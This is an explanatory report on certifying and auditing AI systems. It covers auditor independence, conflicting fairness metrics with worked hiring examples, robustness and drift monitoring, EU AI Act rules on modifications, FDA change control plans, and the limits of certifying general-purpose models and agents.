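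Raji and colleagues want a public board to oversee AI auditors. Their model is the American board that has supervised the auditors of listed companies since the collapse of Enron, an energy company whose auditor also earned large consulting fees from it. An AI board could write rules on independence, forbid auditors to sell their clients other services, and punish violations. It could also make companies change auditors regularly, although the evidence for this is mixed, because a new auditor sees the company afresh but has to learn how it works.

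They also recommend accreditation. Their survey covered 13 audit systems, from organic food to nursing homes, and every system in which companies chose and paid their own outside auditors had some form of it. The EU already expects AI certifiers to be accredited. But Gujarat's auditors also needed official approval, and 29% of their audits under the old system were still false. An accreditation body that checked only qualifications and procedures would probably have missed this. To catch it, the body would have to repeat some of the measurements.

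Honest auditors still need access to the system. Local Law 144 binds employers but not the vendors that build most of the software. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that vendors held back data or cited confidentiality agreements. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, once commissioned an audit that covered only the documentation of a single assessment and included no independent test of its data or models. Raji and colleagues propose giving vetted auditors a legal right to test systems through a controlled connection, as NIST does with face recognition, so that vendors don't have to hand over their models. They also want legal protection for auditors who act responsibly, because companies have threatened outside researchers with lawsuits.

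Random assignment and central payment would be the biggest changes. Raji and colleagues suggest that a regulator or accreditation body pick the auditor, or that a common fund pay for the work. The AI Act generally lets a provider choose its notified body. The Digital Omnibus makes a partial exception when a developer builds a system on its own general-purpose model, in which case the AI Office assigns the work. Using random assignment more widely would require several qualified bodies for each kind of AI, which may be difficult while there are so few. Rechecking a fifth of certified products would be easier to introduce, because companies could keep their certifiers.

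Publishing audit results could expose both bad products and lenient auditors. Raji and colleagues propose a register of all audit results, with summaries open to the public or to vetted applicants. The register should include failures, since otherwise a company could try several certifiers and show customers only the passing result. Gerchick and colleagues also want regulators to keep old audits, because they found that New York employers often replaced last year's report with a new one at the same web address. But publication doesn't always work. Raji and colleagues cite research that found some places inflated restaurant hygiene grades and inspectors had less time for serious hazards.

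A register would also need figures that readers can compare. New York's rules define the impact ratio relative to the group that does best, so no ratio should be above 1. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio above 1 in 54% of the audits, mostly because auditors disagreed about which group to compare against.

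## Whether a certificate can say that a system is fair

New York City tells its auditors which fairness metric to calculate. Elsewhere, someone has to choose one before a certifier can test for fairness. IEEE 3198, an active standard from the engineers' association IEEE (2025), contains the widely used definitions of fairness, their metrics and procedures for testing. The choice matters because a system can do well on one metric and badly on another, and researchers have proved that this is usually unavoidable.

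### Three ways to compare groups

For a program that selects job applicants for interview, the simplest fairness metric compares selection rates, the share of each group that the program selects. New York's impact ratio is one example. This kind of metric doesn't account for which applicants are qualified, meaning that they would do the job well.

Other metrics compare error rates between groups. The false negative rate is the share of qualified applicants whom the program rejects, and the false positive rate is the share of unqualified applicants whom it selects. A program has equal error rates, also called equalised odds, if both rates are the same in every group.

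Predictive value measures the same decisions from the employer's side, as the share of selected applicants who turn out to be qualified. If that share is lower for one group, an employer has a reason to distrust the program's choices from that group, even when the individual applicant is excellent.

### One program, four verdicts

Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two groups. Group A has 500 qualified people and group B has 200. In both groups, the program selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones.

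| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants selected | 400 of 500 | 160 of 200 |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 50 of 500 | 80 of 800 |
| Selection rate | 45% | 24% |
| Predictive value | 400 of 450 (89%) | 160 of 240 (67%) |
| Correct decisions | 85% | 88% |

Suppose four certification schemes test this program, each with its own metric and limit. The limits are invented, except for the ratio of 0.8, which comes from the American four-fifths rule.

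| Requirement | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates within 5 points | No gap | Pass |
| Selection-rate ratio of at least 0.8 | 0.53 | Fail |
| Predictive values within 5 points | 22 points | Fail |
| Overall accuracy within 5 points | 3 points, in group B's favour | Pass |

None of the four testers has made a mistake. The company could truthfully advertise a fairness certificate from either of the schemes it passed. A buyer who saw only the word "fair" would not know that the program selects group A almost twice as often.

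Changing the program to improve its result on one test tends to worsen its result on another. To equalise predictive value, it could select 20 unqualified people from group B instead of 80, so that 160 of the 180 people selected from that group are qualified. An unqualified applicant from group A would then be four times as likely to get an interview as one from group B, and the selection-rate ratio would fall to 0.4. To reach a ratio of 0.8 by selecting more of group B, the program would have to select 360 people from a group with only 200 qualified members. Cutting group A's selections from 450 to 300 could also produce that ratio, but it would not help anyone in group B.

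### Why better engineering doesn't remove the conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains the conflict with a single equation. Let p be the base rate, meaning the share of a group that is qualified. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV is the predictive value:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

The equation comes from counting applicants. In a group of N applicants, the program correctly selects pN(1 − FNR). Multiplying this by (1 − PPV) / PPV gives the number it selects wrongly, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N unqualified applicants gives the false positive rate. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the program selects no qualified applicants, which makes it useless, or no unqualified ones, which makes its PPV equal to 1.

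In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar theorem for programs that give each person a probability of being qualified. They required the probabilities to be calibrated in each group, so that 70% of the people given a score of 70% are qualified in both groups. They also required qualified people to have the same average score in both groups, and likewise unqualified people. A program can meet all these conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same share of qualified people. The theorem applies to human judges as well as to software.

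Allowing small gaps doesn't solve the certifier's problem, because Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a program can nearly meet the conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' base rates are nearly equal. But base rates are sometimes close in practice. If group B had 450 qualified people instead of 200, the same program would have a selection-rate ratio of 0.92 and a gap in predictive value of about two points, and would pass all four tests. So a certifier should find out the base rates before anyone argues about metrics.

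The best-known dispute of this kind concerns COMPAS, Northpointe's program for scoring a defendant's risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. Northpointe replied that a high-risk rating meant much the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Chouldechova examined the records of 6,150 defendants and found that both were right. In these records, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years, so a program whose high-risk rating meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups had to have unequal error rates.

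Base rates can be misleading too. Kleinberg and colleagues describe reoffending, for these tools, as future arrest. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, its recorded base rate is too high, and a program with equal measured error rates may still treat that group worse. A hiring test has the same weakness if "qualified" means rated well by a prejudiced manager.

### The gaps that EmoTorch's makers accepted

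When Autischer and colleagues assessed EmoTorch, their rebuilt emotion-recognition model, they judged fairness by comparing accuracy across groups. The model was right for 69.78% of female faces and 66.22% of male faces, a gap of 3.56 points. Accuracy was nearly 70% for white people, 67% for Asian people and 62% for African-American people, and the largest gap was 7.85 points. The researchers called this acceptable but did not say how large a gap would be unacceptable, or why.

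Accuracy was above 68% for people under 70 and 45.61% for those aged 70 or more. The researchers accepted this because they could find no more training images of old people, and because old people were not the art installation's main audience. They added that the problem would have to be solved before the system could be certified for other uses. Yet in their summary they describe the gaps as within acceptable bounds "across all tested categories", which is hard to reconcile with a gap of over 22 points between age groups.

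The argument about the audience may be reasonable for an art installation. But the model's makers decided that the gap was acceptable, apparently after seeing the result, and the paper doesn't mention consulting any older visitors. They could instead have claimed adequate performance only for people under 70. A gallery that expected many older visitors would then have known to ask for more evidence.

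Accuracy alone is also a poor measure of fairness. In the hiring example, accuracy is slightly higher for group B because the program correctly rejects so many of that group's unqualified members. An emotion model could be equally accurate for two groups while mistaking calm faces for angry ones in one group and angry faces for calm ones in the other. Those mistakes would have very different consequences at a security gate.

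### How many people a fairness test needs

The text of the EmoTorch paper doesn't give the number of test images in each group. The smallest group that could produce the 45.61% score for old people is 57 images, with 26 correct. If the group was that small, the true accuracy for old people could plausibly be anywhere from 33% to 58%. The model would still be worse on old faces than on young ones, but the size of the gap would be uncertain.

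Gaps are harder to measure than single rates because both groups' figures are uncertain. Suppose a scheme allowed a gap of up to 10 points between two racial groups. A tester who measured a gap of 7.85 points for EmoTorch would need about 2,600 independent faces in each group to show with 95% confidence that it met this limit.

Tests of error rates need even more people, because applicants who aren't qualified provide no information about the false negative rate. The table shows how many people the tester needs for a 90% chance of passing a hiring program that really selects 80% of qualified applicants in both groups, while keeping the risk of passing a program whose gap between the groups is at the limit to 5%.

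| Largest gap allowed | Qualified people needed per group | Applicants needed from group B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 350 | 1,700 |
| 5 points | 1,400 | 6,900 |
| 2 points | 8,700 | 43,000 |

The 2,000 applicants in the example would therefore be too few to show that the program meets a 5-point limit. It selected exactly 80% of the qualified people in each group, but there were 500 qualified people in one group and 200 in the other, so the tester could rule out only gaps larger than about 5.5 points.

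A test needs many more people when it covers combinations of groups. A program may treat women and black people well on average but fail black women. EmoTorch's two genders, three racial groups and five age groups make 30 combinations, so a full test with 1,400 people in each would need 42,000 people.

Some people don't belong to any group large enough to test. OCAD University's *Trust Meter Technical Specification* (2026), written to support a Canadian standard on accessible AI, addresses outliers, people whose data lies at or beyond the edge of the examples a model was trained on. Someone with a rare condition that affects how her face moves might be an outlier. A certificate that compares group averages offers her very little protection, and a right to have a person make the decision would protect her better.

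### When software guesses the groups

EmoTorch's group labels came from FairFace, a program that estimates race, sex and age from a photograph. Any mistakes it made would probably have made the emotion model look fairer. If a share e of each of two equally large groups ends up in the other, and these mistakes have nothing to do with the emotion model's errors, then

measured gap = (1 − 2e) × true gap

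With 10% of the labels wrong, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 8. A 9-point limit would therefore give companies an incentive to pass by using worse labelling software.

The mistakes in the labels may also be related to the model's errors. For example, both programs might make more mistakes on dark or blurred photographs, which could make the measured gap too large or too small. A tester can check by asking a sample of the people photographed how they describe themselves and comparing their answers with the labels. If the two kinds of mistakes are unrelated, she can use the formula to correct the measured gap, but otherwise she needs better labels.

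### Permission to use sensitive data

Asking people directly raises a legal problem. EU data protection law generally forbids companies from processing "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health, but not sex or age. A company that obeys this rule by never recording ethnic origin can't easily find out whether its software works worse for some ethnic groups.

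The AI Act originally made an exception only for providers of high-risk systems. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council moved the exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. The club that runs the stadium software could therefore test it for ethnic bias under the stadium's lighting, without depending on the manufacturer. The lawmakers give the example of tools that score applications for public permits, where bias could shut some groups out of public services.

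The conditions are strict. The organisation must be unable to find and correct the bias effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, and must record why. It must protect the data, limit its reuse and control who sees it. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. For the newly covered organisations, the bias must also be of a kind likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The article permits these organisations to test for such bias but doesn't require them to.

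The condition that other parties may not receive or access the sensitive data could get in the way of certification, because a voluntary certifier would seem to count as another party. She could write the test and have the company's staff run it and send her the totals, but she would have to trust the company's labels. She could also recruit her own volunteers and ask for their explicit consent, which is a separate legal basis. Notified bodies may be in a better position, since Annex VII of the AI Act gives them access to a provider's datasets where they need it. It is unclear how that right fits with the new condition.

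### India's fairness score

India has gone further than most countries in writing a standard specifically for AI fairness. Its Telecommunication Engineering Centre, part of the telecommunications department, published TEC 57050:2023, which covers how to assess and rate a system's fairness. A developer answers a questionnaire about the risk of bias, chooses metrics and thresholds to suit the use, and then tests the system. According to Agarwal and Nene, the standard covers only data in rows and columns, and models trained on examples with known answers. It would suit the hiring program but not the stadium software. *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard* (2025) proposes extending the standard to images, text and generative AI.

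The government has paid for a tool to carry out the assessment. Prakash, Prasad and Agarwal (2026), in *Nishpaksh*, describe how it combines several metrics into one score. For each sensitive attribute, such as sex, the tool calculates n fairness metrics, M₁ to Mₙ, and compares them with the values M′₁ to M′ₙ of a reference model that is supposed to be fair. The Bias Index is the typical distance between them, and the Fairness Score combines the indices for all m attributes:

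BI = √[(1/n) Σ (Mⱼ − M′ⱼ)²]

FS = 1 − √[(1/m) Σ BIᵢ²]

A score of 1 therefore means that the system matches the reference model, which is a good result only if the reference model is fair. In the tool's own trial, Prakash and colleagues trained a "fair" reference model and a racially biased one on the COMPAS data. They write that the fair model came closest to parity, but in their results it has a larger gap between groups than the biased model on all five metrics. Its selection rates differ by 18.7 points, compared with 10.6 for the biased model.

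Those figures give the biased model a Bias Index of about 0.20, while the reference model's is 0 by definition. If perfect parity is the reference instead, the biased model scores 0.18 and the "fair" one 0.38, which reverses their order. The researchers may have swapped two columns, or the columns may describe different attributes. Even so, a certifier who relied on the score would not know that anything was wrong.

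A combined score also hides the conflict between metrics. With perfect parity as the reference, the hiring program above would score about 0.60 on the same five metrics, and a reader couldn't tell from that score that its error rates are equal. The tool also reports the separate metrics, with confidence intervals, and these would be more useful on a certificate. Its value is still unproven for the problems that justify a national tool, such as bias by caste or region, because the trial used records of American defendants.

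Certification was still at an early stage when Agarwal and Nene described it in 2025. They reported proposals for universities to set up voluntary assessment laboratories, because universities have fewer commercial conflicts of interest than private auditors. It is unclear whether anyone has issued a certificate since. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2025) is a draft that would adopt an existing international report on measuring bias. According to Business Standard's *Trai proposes AI governance framework, accountability rules for telcos* (2026), India's telecoms regulator proposed rules in October 2026 that would require operators to have board-approved AI policies, classify risks, provide human oversight and report serious incidents. Operators could meet these requirements without measuring fairness gaps.

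### Who should choose the metric

Schweighofer and colleagues want the company to set the fairness metrics and their limits before the test, as it does for accuracy. The limits should reflect the harm a decision can do to the person it affects, such as a lost job or a more expensive loan. The company must also justify any change it makes to narrow a gap between groups, because beyond a certain point, narrowing the gap makes the system less accurate. A certificate can then require both a minimum accuracy and a maximum gap. This would have forced EmoTorch's makers to decide about people over 70 before they saw the test score.

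Others doubt that a number can settle the matter. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and her own arithmetic supports this. Suppose a court gives everyone rated high-risk the longest permitted sentence and everyone else the shortest. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between two groups is

(longest sentence − shortest sentence) × gap in false positive rates

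If a high-risk rating adds 20 months to a prison sentence, a gap of 10 points means an average of two extra months in prison per person for the worse-treated group. If the same rating led only to a two-minute check at a gate, the gap would mean an average of 12 extra seconds. Where a high-risk rating brings extra support instead of punishment, the group with more false positives gets more help. The same gap could therefore be intolerable, trivial or even welcome, depending on how the rating is used. IEEE has a working group on criteria for trustworthy AI, including fairness, from which assessors could select those that fit regional norms, law and culture.

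Judging fairness in context ought to involve the people affected, but few schemes have a way to do this. *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* (Forster, Autischer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a job-matching system in which three software agents rank matches on behalf of candidates, companies and regulators, and a voting rule combines the rankings. If a fairness metric crosses a fixed threshold, the system must produce new recommendations; it only logs smaller deviations. This makes the trade-offs visible, but the result depends on the voting rule, and somebody still has to decide what the candidates' agent should prioritize. The proposal has no results from real job seekers, and asking some of them would be a simpler way to involve them.

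The two views can be combined if the judgement comes before the testing. People affected by the hiring program could help decide whether a wrongful rejection matters more than an unequal selection rate, and which groups to compare. The tester would then apply the agreed figures without exceptions. Neither the company nor its auditor has much authority to make these choices, and Schweighofer and colleagues also see such trade-offs as a matter for society and lawmakers. For hiring or policing, a legislature or regulator should set the limits, as American regulators did with the four-fifths rule. The AI Act requires providers to look for bias but, as Agarwal and Nene point out, sets no benchmarks for fairness.

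Whoever chooses the metric, the certificate should name it, along with the groups, the limit and the measured gap, and give the results on the main competing metrics. It should also state the base rates, because they can change while the software stays the same. If the number of qualified applicants in group B rose from 200 to 300, the hiring program's error rates could remain as certified, but its predictive value for that group would rise from 67% to 77%.

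## Whether test results hold when conditions or the system change

An error rate or fairness gap on a certificate comes from testing one version of a system under particular conditions, and it can stop being true in three ways. The system may receive an input unlike any in the test, such as a face in thick fog. The inputs, or how they relate to the right answers, may change over months, which engineers call drift. Or the company may update the system, so customers no longer use the version the laboratory tested.

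### Tests with disturbed inputs

Schweighofer and colleagues define robustness as keeping a certain level of performance when inputs deviate from the application domain. To measure it, a tester alters ordinary test cases by known amounts. Billeter, Brunner and colleagues describe an early version of the Swiss certAInty scheme in *Certification Scheme For Artificial Intelligence Based Systems*. They suggest adding random noise, rotating images, changing the lighting and simulating weather.

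The scheme treats small disturbances as part of regular use, large ones as robustness cases, and conditions beyond those, where the system may not work properly, as out of domain. For the stadium software, drizzle could be a small disturbance, heavy rain a large one, and fog that hides the gate out of domain. Because the applicant describes the conditions of use, it can excuse poor performance in heavy rain by declaring heavy rain out of domain. That is acceptable only if the club can see from the certificate that heavy rain is excluded.

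A good result applies only to the disturbance tested. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that must keep a minimum accuracy under random noise of a stated severity. Passing that test doesn't show how the classifier performs under blur, fog or changes in lighting. A buyer can therefore learn little from the word "robust" on a certificate unless the certificate also states the type and strength of the disturbance.

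### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A system that can't handle an input should at least detect this and hand the case to a person. In theory, an input x is unfamiliar if its probability p(x) in the application domain is below some small threshold. Nobody knows p(x) for photographs, so developers use substitutes. One method uses a neural network to reduce each photograph to a short list of numbers, then measures how far the new photograph's numbers are from those of the training photographs. Another uses a program to compress and reconstruct the new photograph, then measures the error, which is larger for unfamiliar pictures.

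Schweighofer and colleagues require the company to choose the alarm threshold using one set of data and test the detector on another. They also check what the system does after an alarm. The threshold is a compromise between missing unreliable photographs and raising false alarms. Suppose a detector flags 95% of foggy photographs and 2% of clear ones. With 30,000 visitors a day, it would let 1,500 unreliable photographs through on a foggy day and send 600 visitors to the stewards unnecessarily on a clear day.

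### What "certified robustness" guarantees

In machine learning research, "certified robustness" means a mathematical proof that no change to a particular input, up to a set size, can alter the model's answer. The proof does not have to involve a certification body.

A very simple program shows how this works. It multiplies the brightness of each pixel, a number from 0 to 1, by a fixed weight, and reports a match if the total is above zero:

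s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

If an attacker can change each pixel by at most ε, he can lower s by at most ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|). If s is 1.2 for one photograph and the absolute weights add up to 20, no change of less than 1.2 / 20 = 0.06 per pixel can undo the match. That is about 15 steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale. For a deep network, verification software has to work out the range of possible values at every layer, which can take a lot of computing.

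This guarantee is much narrower than a product certificate. It covers one photograph, so the next visitor's photograph needs its own calculation. It shows only that the answer won't change, not that the answer is right. Researchers also often set ε at 8 of the 255 steps, a change that people hardly notice. A cap or a turned head changes many pixels by far more, though a steward would still recognise the fan.

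A tester can calculate the guarantee for a random sample of photographs and report how many are both classified correctly and covered by the guarantee. The figure is useful, but like any test score, it applies to future visitors only if the sample represents them.

### Counting errors after the certificate

Drift is easiest to detect when somebody can check the answers. Suppose the paint shop's scratch detector has a certificate giving an error rate of 6%, and a worker re-examines 500 randomly chosen parts each month. She expects about 30 errors. The count varies by chance, with a standard deviation of

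√(500 × 0.06 × 0.94) ≈ 5.3

One month she finds 45 errors, which is 15 more than expected, or about 2.8 standard deviations. If the error rate were still 6%, she would find 45 or more in only about one month in 200, so something has probably changed. The lamp over the conveyor may be failing, or the factory may have switched to a glossier paint.

This calculation treats the certified 6% as exact. If the laboratory had obtained it from 30 errors in 500 cases, both figures would be uncertain, and the gap between them would be only 1.8 standard deviations. A certificate should therefore state how many cases its error rate is based on.

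Checking every month creates the problem of multiple tests again. The worker could keep the risk of a false alarm below 5% in a single check by setting the alarm at 40 errors. But over a year of monthly checks, a detector that hadn't changed would have a 40% chance of causing at least one false alarm. Dividing 5% by 12 limits the risk to 0.42% per check, which raises the alarm threshold to 46 errors.

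| Alarm level | Chance of a false alarm within a year | Chance of noticing in one month that the error rate has risen to 9% |
|---|---|---|
| 40 errors | 40% | 80% |
| 46 errors | 4% | 46% |

At the stricter level, the month with 45 errors would fall just short of raising the alarm. The worker can compensate by also testing the combined total across months, with an allowance for the extra test. If she finds 42 errors the following month, the two-month total is 87 in 1,000 cases, which is 3.6 standard deviations above the expected 60.

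### Watching the inputs instead

Companies often can't check enough of a system's answers, so they have to look for changes in its inputs instead. In the method of Schweighofer and colleagues, a neural network reduces each picture to a few numbers, and a statistical test compares recent pictures with the original test data. If they differ, the company checks some recent answers to find out whether the change did any harm. For example, the test will detect a change if a factory starts painting more of its parts red, but this doesn't matter if the system works as well on red parts as on the others.

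Monitoring inputs has a mathematical justification:

|error rate before − error rate after| ≤ d

Here d is the total variation distance between the old and new inputs, which is the largest change in how often any set of inputs occurs. If a tenth of the parts now have a colour the factory never used before, and nothing else has changed, d is 0.1, so the error rate can rise by at most 10 percentage points.

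The formula assumes that the right answer for each picture stays the same. Suppose a carmaker starts rejecting fine scratches that it used to accept. The pictures look the same as before, so the input test finds nothing, but the detector now passes many parts that it should reject. To catch these errors, someone has to check the detector's answers against the new rule.

### When an update needs a new assessment

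Retraining on recent data is the usual remedy for drift, but it changes the network's parameters, and the old test results apply only to the exact parameters that the laboratory tested. A retrained network can also lose abilities it had, which is called catastrophic forgetting. For example, the stadium software might do worse in daylight after a winter of retraining on floodlit matches.

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" of a high-risk system. The amended text defines this as a change after the system goes on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. The change must also affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the system's intended purpose (text reproduced in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). According to *Evolving AI Systems under the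 AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), general EU guidance on product law lets companies skip tests of anything the change didn't affect.

Schnurr uses the example of a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer later uses it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds an analysis of video recordings. These changes are probably substantial, and the retailer would take over the legal duties of the provider. Other cases are less clear:

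- The retailer retrains the software on the past year's applications, and its accuracy shifts slightly between groups.
- The retailer lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using a setting that the vendor supplied.
- The vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the software with a newer one.

Even a seemingly minor change, such as lowering the cut-off, can alter every group's selection rate and error rates while the model stays the same. In June 2026, the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on where to draw the line.

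Drift seems to fall outside the definition, which requires a change to the system. If the scratch detector's error rate doubles because the lamp has faded, the provider should discover the problem through the monitoring it must do after sale, but the discovery does not automatically trigger a new assessment.

The definition also works badly for systems that depend on each other. Schnurr describes a hospital where one program rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses the rating to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The maker of the first program recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, which makes its ratings more accurate for elderly patients. The second program now receives ratings on a different scale from the one its developers tested, so it may perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

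### Approving changes in advance

Changes that a provider planned in its first assessment don't count as substantial, so providers have a reason to describe their plans as broadly as possible. A line such as "we will retrain the model on new data" could cover almost anything. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, asks for much more detail.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how a manufacturer can include future changes in its application for an AI device. The plan has three parts: a description of each change, the methods for collecting data and for retraining, testing and releasing the new version, and an assessment of the benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each. The guidance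 is not binding, and manufacturers may propose another approach. The FDA's August 2025 edition keeps the same three parts.

In a 2024 draft on medical devices generally, the FDA wrote that a change control plan should contain "only a few, specific modifications that can be verified and validated", as quoted in King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices*. According to the FDA's slides on that draft, the plan should also set the acceptance criteria in advance. For example, a company that makes software for assessing skin lesions might plan to retrain it for new phone cameras, provided it still detects at least 95% of melanomas in fresh photographs from those phones. If the new version detects only 93%, the company can't release it under the plan. Extending the software to another disease would be a different change and might need a new application.

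The FDA's approach is a better model for AI certificates than the AI Act's open-ended exception, because an outsider judges both the change and its pass mark before the company has results to defend. But the company still runs the tests itself, and the FDA doesn't examine each result before release, so a company could retrain and retest until one version passed by luck.

Schweighofer and colleagues describe the fallback procedure, which keeps the total risk of approving any inadequate version below 5% by dividing that 5% among the planned updates. With five updates and equal shares, the tester checks the first at the 1% level. If it passes, its 1% carries over and she checks the second at 2%. If that passes too, she checks the third at 3%. If the third fails, she loses the accumulated allowance and checks the fourth at 1%. She still needs new test cases for each update.

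### Separate verdicts for data, training and model

A certifier also needs to know which evidence an update has made out of date. *Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications* (Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues, 2023) starts from the assessment of ordinary software, where certifiers specify a property, such as confidentiality, then the target to examine, and then how to collect evidence. For machine learning, the paper argues that the definition of the property should include the test method, because "robust against attacks" has no clear meaning until someone specifies the attacks. It also divides the target into the training data, the training process and the trained model.

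They tried this on a program that detects malware from measurements of a computer's performance. The property was robustness against attackers who disguise malware by disturbing those measurements.

| Target | Evidence required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | No samples planted by an attacker | None found: pass |
| Training process | Use of two techniques that strengthen models against attack | Neither used: fail |
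| Trained model | Detects more than 95% of disguised malware | Detected none: fail |

Anisetti and colleagues argue that the failure in training explains the failure of the model. This is plausible, but they don't report retraining the detector with the missing techniques to see whether it improved. Their division between the training process and the model helps certifiers find faults and keep records. If a company adds new data but trains in the same way, the certifier can keep her findings on the training process. She still has to repeat the test of the model because any retraining changes the parameters, and this test is usually the most important one for a customer.

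The proposal to allow a separate certificate for each target is riskier. The maker of this detector could advertise that its training data was certified for robustness, even though the product missed every piece of disguised malware. Certifiers should issue the three results only together.

### What robustness auditors are asked to check

Owotogbe and colleagues compiled the most detailed list of what a robustness audit should include. They derived 43 requirements from 74 studies, asked 128 practitioners to rate them, and added one more from their comments. An auditor should define which disturbances the claim covers, test under those conditions, and state what she couldn't examine. She should check that the company monitors the system against fixed thresholds and keeps logs that would let her reconstruct a failure. If a lack of money or computing power limits the testing, she should narrow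 her conclusion to match.

The requirements contain no pass marks, and nobody has yet evaluated them in real audits. Practitioners agreed with 81% of the statements they rated, and at least 72% supported each requirement, so the survey is little help in deciding which requirements to drop when time is short. The sample was also inexperienced. More than half the respondents were under 25, and only 29 had worked on monitoring robustness after a system went into use. Their approval shows that people in the field find the list sensible, but not that it helps auditors find faults.

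### Expiry dates and broken assumptions

Giving a certificate an expiry date is the simplest protection against change. acatech's *Certification of AI* (2020), which summarises a white paper by the German expert platform Plattform Lernende Systeme, says systems that keep learning may need regular recertification. But Jörn Müller-Quade, a cryptographer who helped lead the work, warned that companies sometimes stop developing software because recertifying it costs too much. A company might leave a known fault unfixed to avoid paying for a new assessment.

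A certificate's fixed expiry date also has little to do with when problems arise. A company that retrains its model every three months will release about twelve versions under a single three-year certificate. The owner of an unchanged product in an unchanged factory will have to pay for a new test it hardly needs when the certificate expires.

A certificate could instead list its assumptions and lapse when one of them fails. For the scratch detector, these might be the software version, the type of lamp and a limit on monthly errors. The version is easy to check with a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model file. The code changes if anyone alters a parameter. Checking the error limit takes more work, about eight hours a month to re-examine 500 parts at one minute each.

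The maker shouldn't do this counting alone, because it has the most to lose from an alarm. The factory is better placed, since it has the parts and pays for missed scratches. The certifier could recheck a random share of the results, as the independent technicians did in Gujarat. Relying on the customer works less well when the customer benefits from the errors or isn't harmed by them. For example, a football club may not mind stopping a few more innocent fans.

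An alarm should first trigger a retest on fresh cases, because even a stable system will occasionally exceed its limit by chance. If the certificate lapsed immediately, a hospital might have to switch off a program that was working properly.

Monthly samples do little to detect rare, dangerous errors. Suppose a certificate sets a limit of one error in 10,000 cases, and the true rate rises to one in 1,000. A sample of 500 would contain no errors 61% of the time. For products with such errors, incident reports and a full retest at a fixed date are more realistic. Most certificates probably need both conditions and an expiry date, because an expiry date also covers changes that nobody thought to list. Owotogbe and colleagues likewise call for reassessment at planned intervals and after important changes.

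Neither method works well if the company doesn't know its product has changed. The requirement that Owotogbe and colleagues added after their survey covers models, data and services from outside suppliers, which auditors often have little access to. If the stadium software sends its pictures to another company's model over the internet, that company could replace the model overnight without changing the fingerprint of the software on the club's computers.

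## Whether general-purpose models and agents can be certified

The model that a supplier can replace overnight is often a general-purpose model, built for many tasks and rented over the internet to many companies. Companies also use such models to run agents, programs that choose and carry out actions such as looking up an order or paying a refund. A certifier has to decide whether to examine the model, one deployed use of it, or the company that developed it.

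### A product with no single intended use

Performance tests, assessment catalogues and ISO/IEC 42001 all start from the product's intended use. For a general-purpose model, the application domain is close to anything a person might type. Nobody can draw a random sample from that domain, so a score of 94% on a chosen set of questions is evidence only about similar questions.

Right answers are also harder to define for general-purpose models. The stadium software either recognises a banned fan or misses him, but when a model summarises a tenant's complaint, several different summaries may be good, and two competent readers can disagree about whether one of them leaves out something important. The measured error rate then depends partly on who grades the summaries.

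A model's behaviour also depends on its setup, including the customer's standing instructions, the documents it can search, the filters on its answers and the tools it can use. An agent with 20 optional tools has about a million (2²⁰) possible combinations of tools, even if its instructions stay the same. Errors also accumulate over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 50-step task without error only about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰), assuming its steps are independent and it never corrects a mistake.

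### Audits of how the parts work together

Belo, an Argentine financial technology company, lost access to Anthropic's Claude model without warning, which disrupted more than 60 accounts. No test of Claude's answers would have revealed this risk. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) uses the case to argue for system integration audits, which examine how components, people and other systems work together.

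One review screened 4,259 documents and found 58 that made integration central to an AI audit. Some of these examined connections inside one system, such as whether a hospital's data transfer garbles the records that reach a diagnostic model. Others examined how people use a system, or what happens when one AI system feeds another, such as when a language model summarises patient records for a program that predicts risk. General-purpose models mostly appear in such chains, but the audits usually assessed the model and the downstream product separately and rarely traced a fault from one to the other.

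In 38 of the 58 documents (65.5%), the researchers proposed an audit method or concept rather than applying an existing one. The documents covered 33 qualities, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. Over half didn't specify who the auditor was, and nearly three-quarters relied on internal auditing. Davis and colleagues expect a formal audit to have an independent auditor, a standard to audit against, and tests of the whole system. They conclude that most of this work is closer to evaluation, which measures or describes a system without meeting those conditions.

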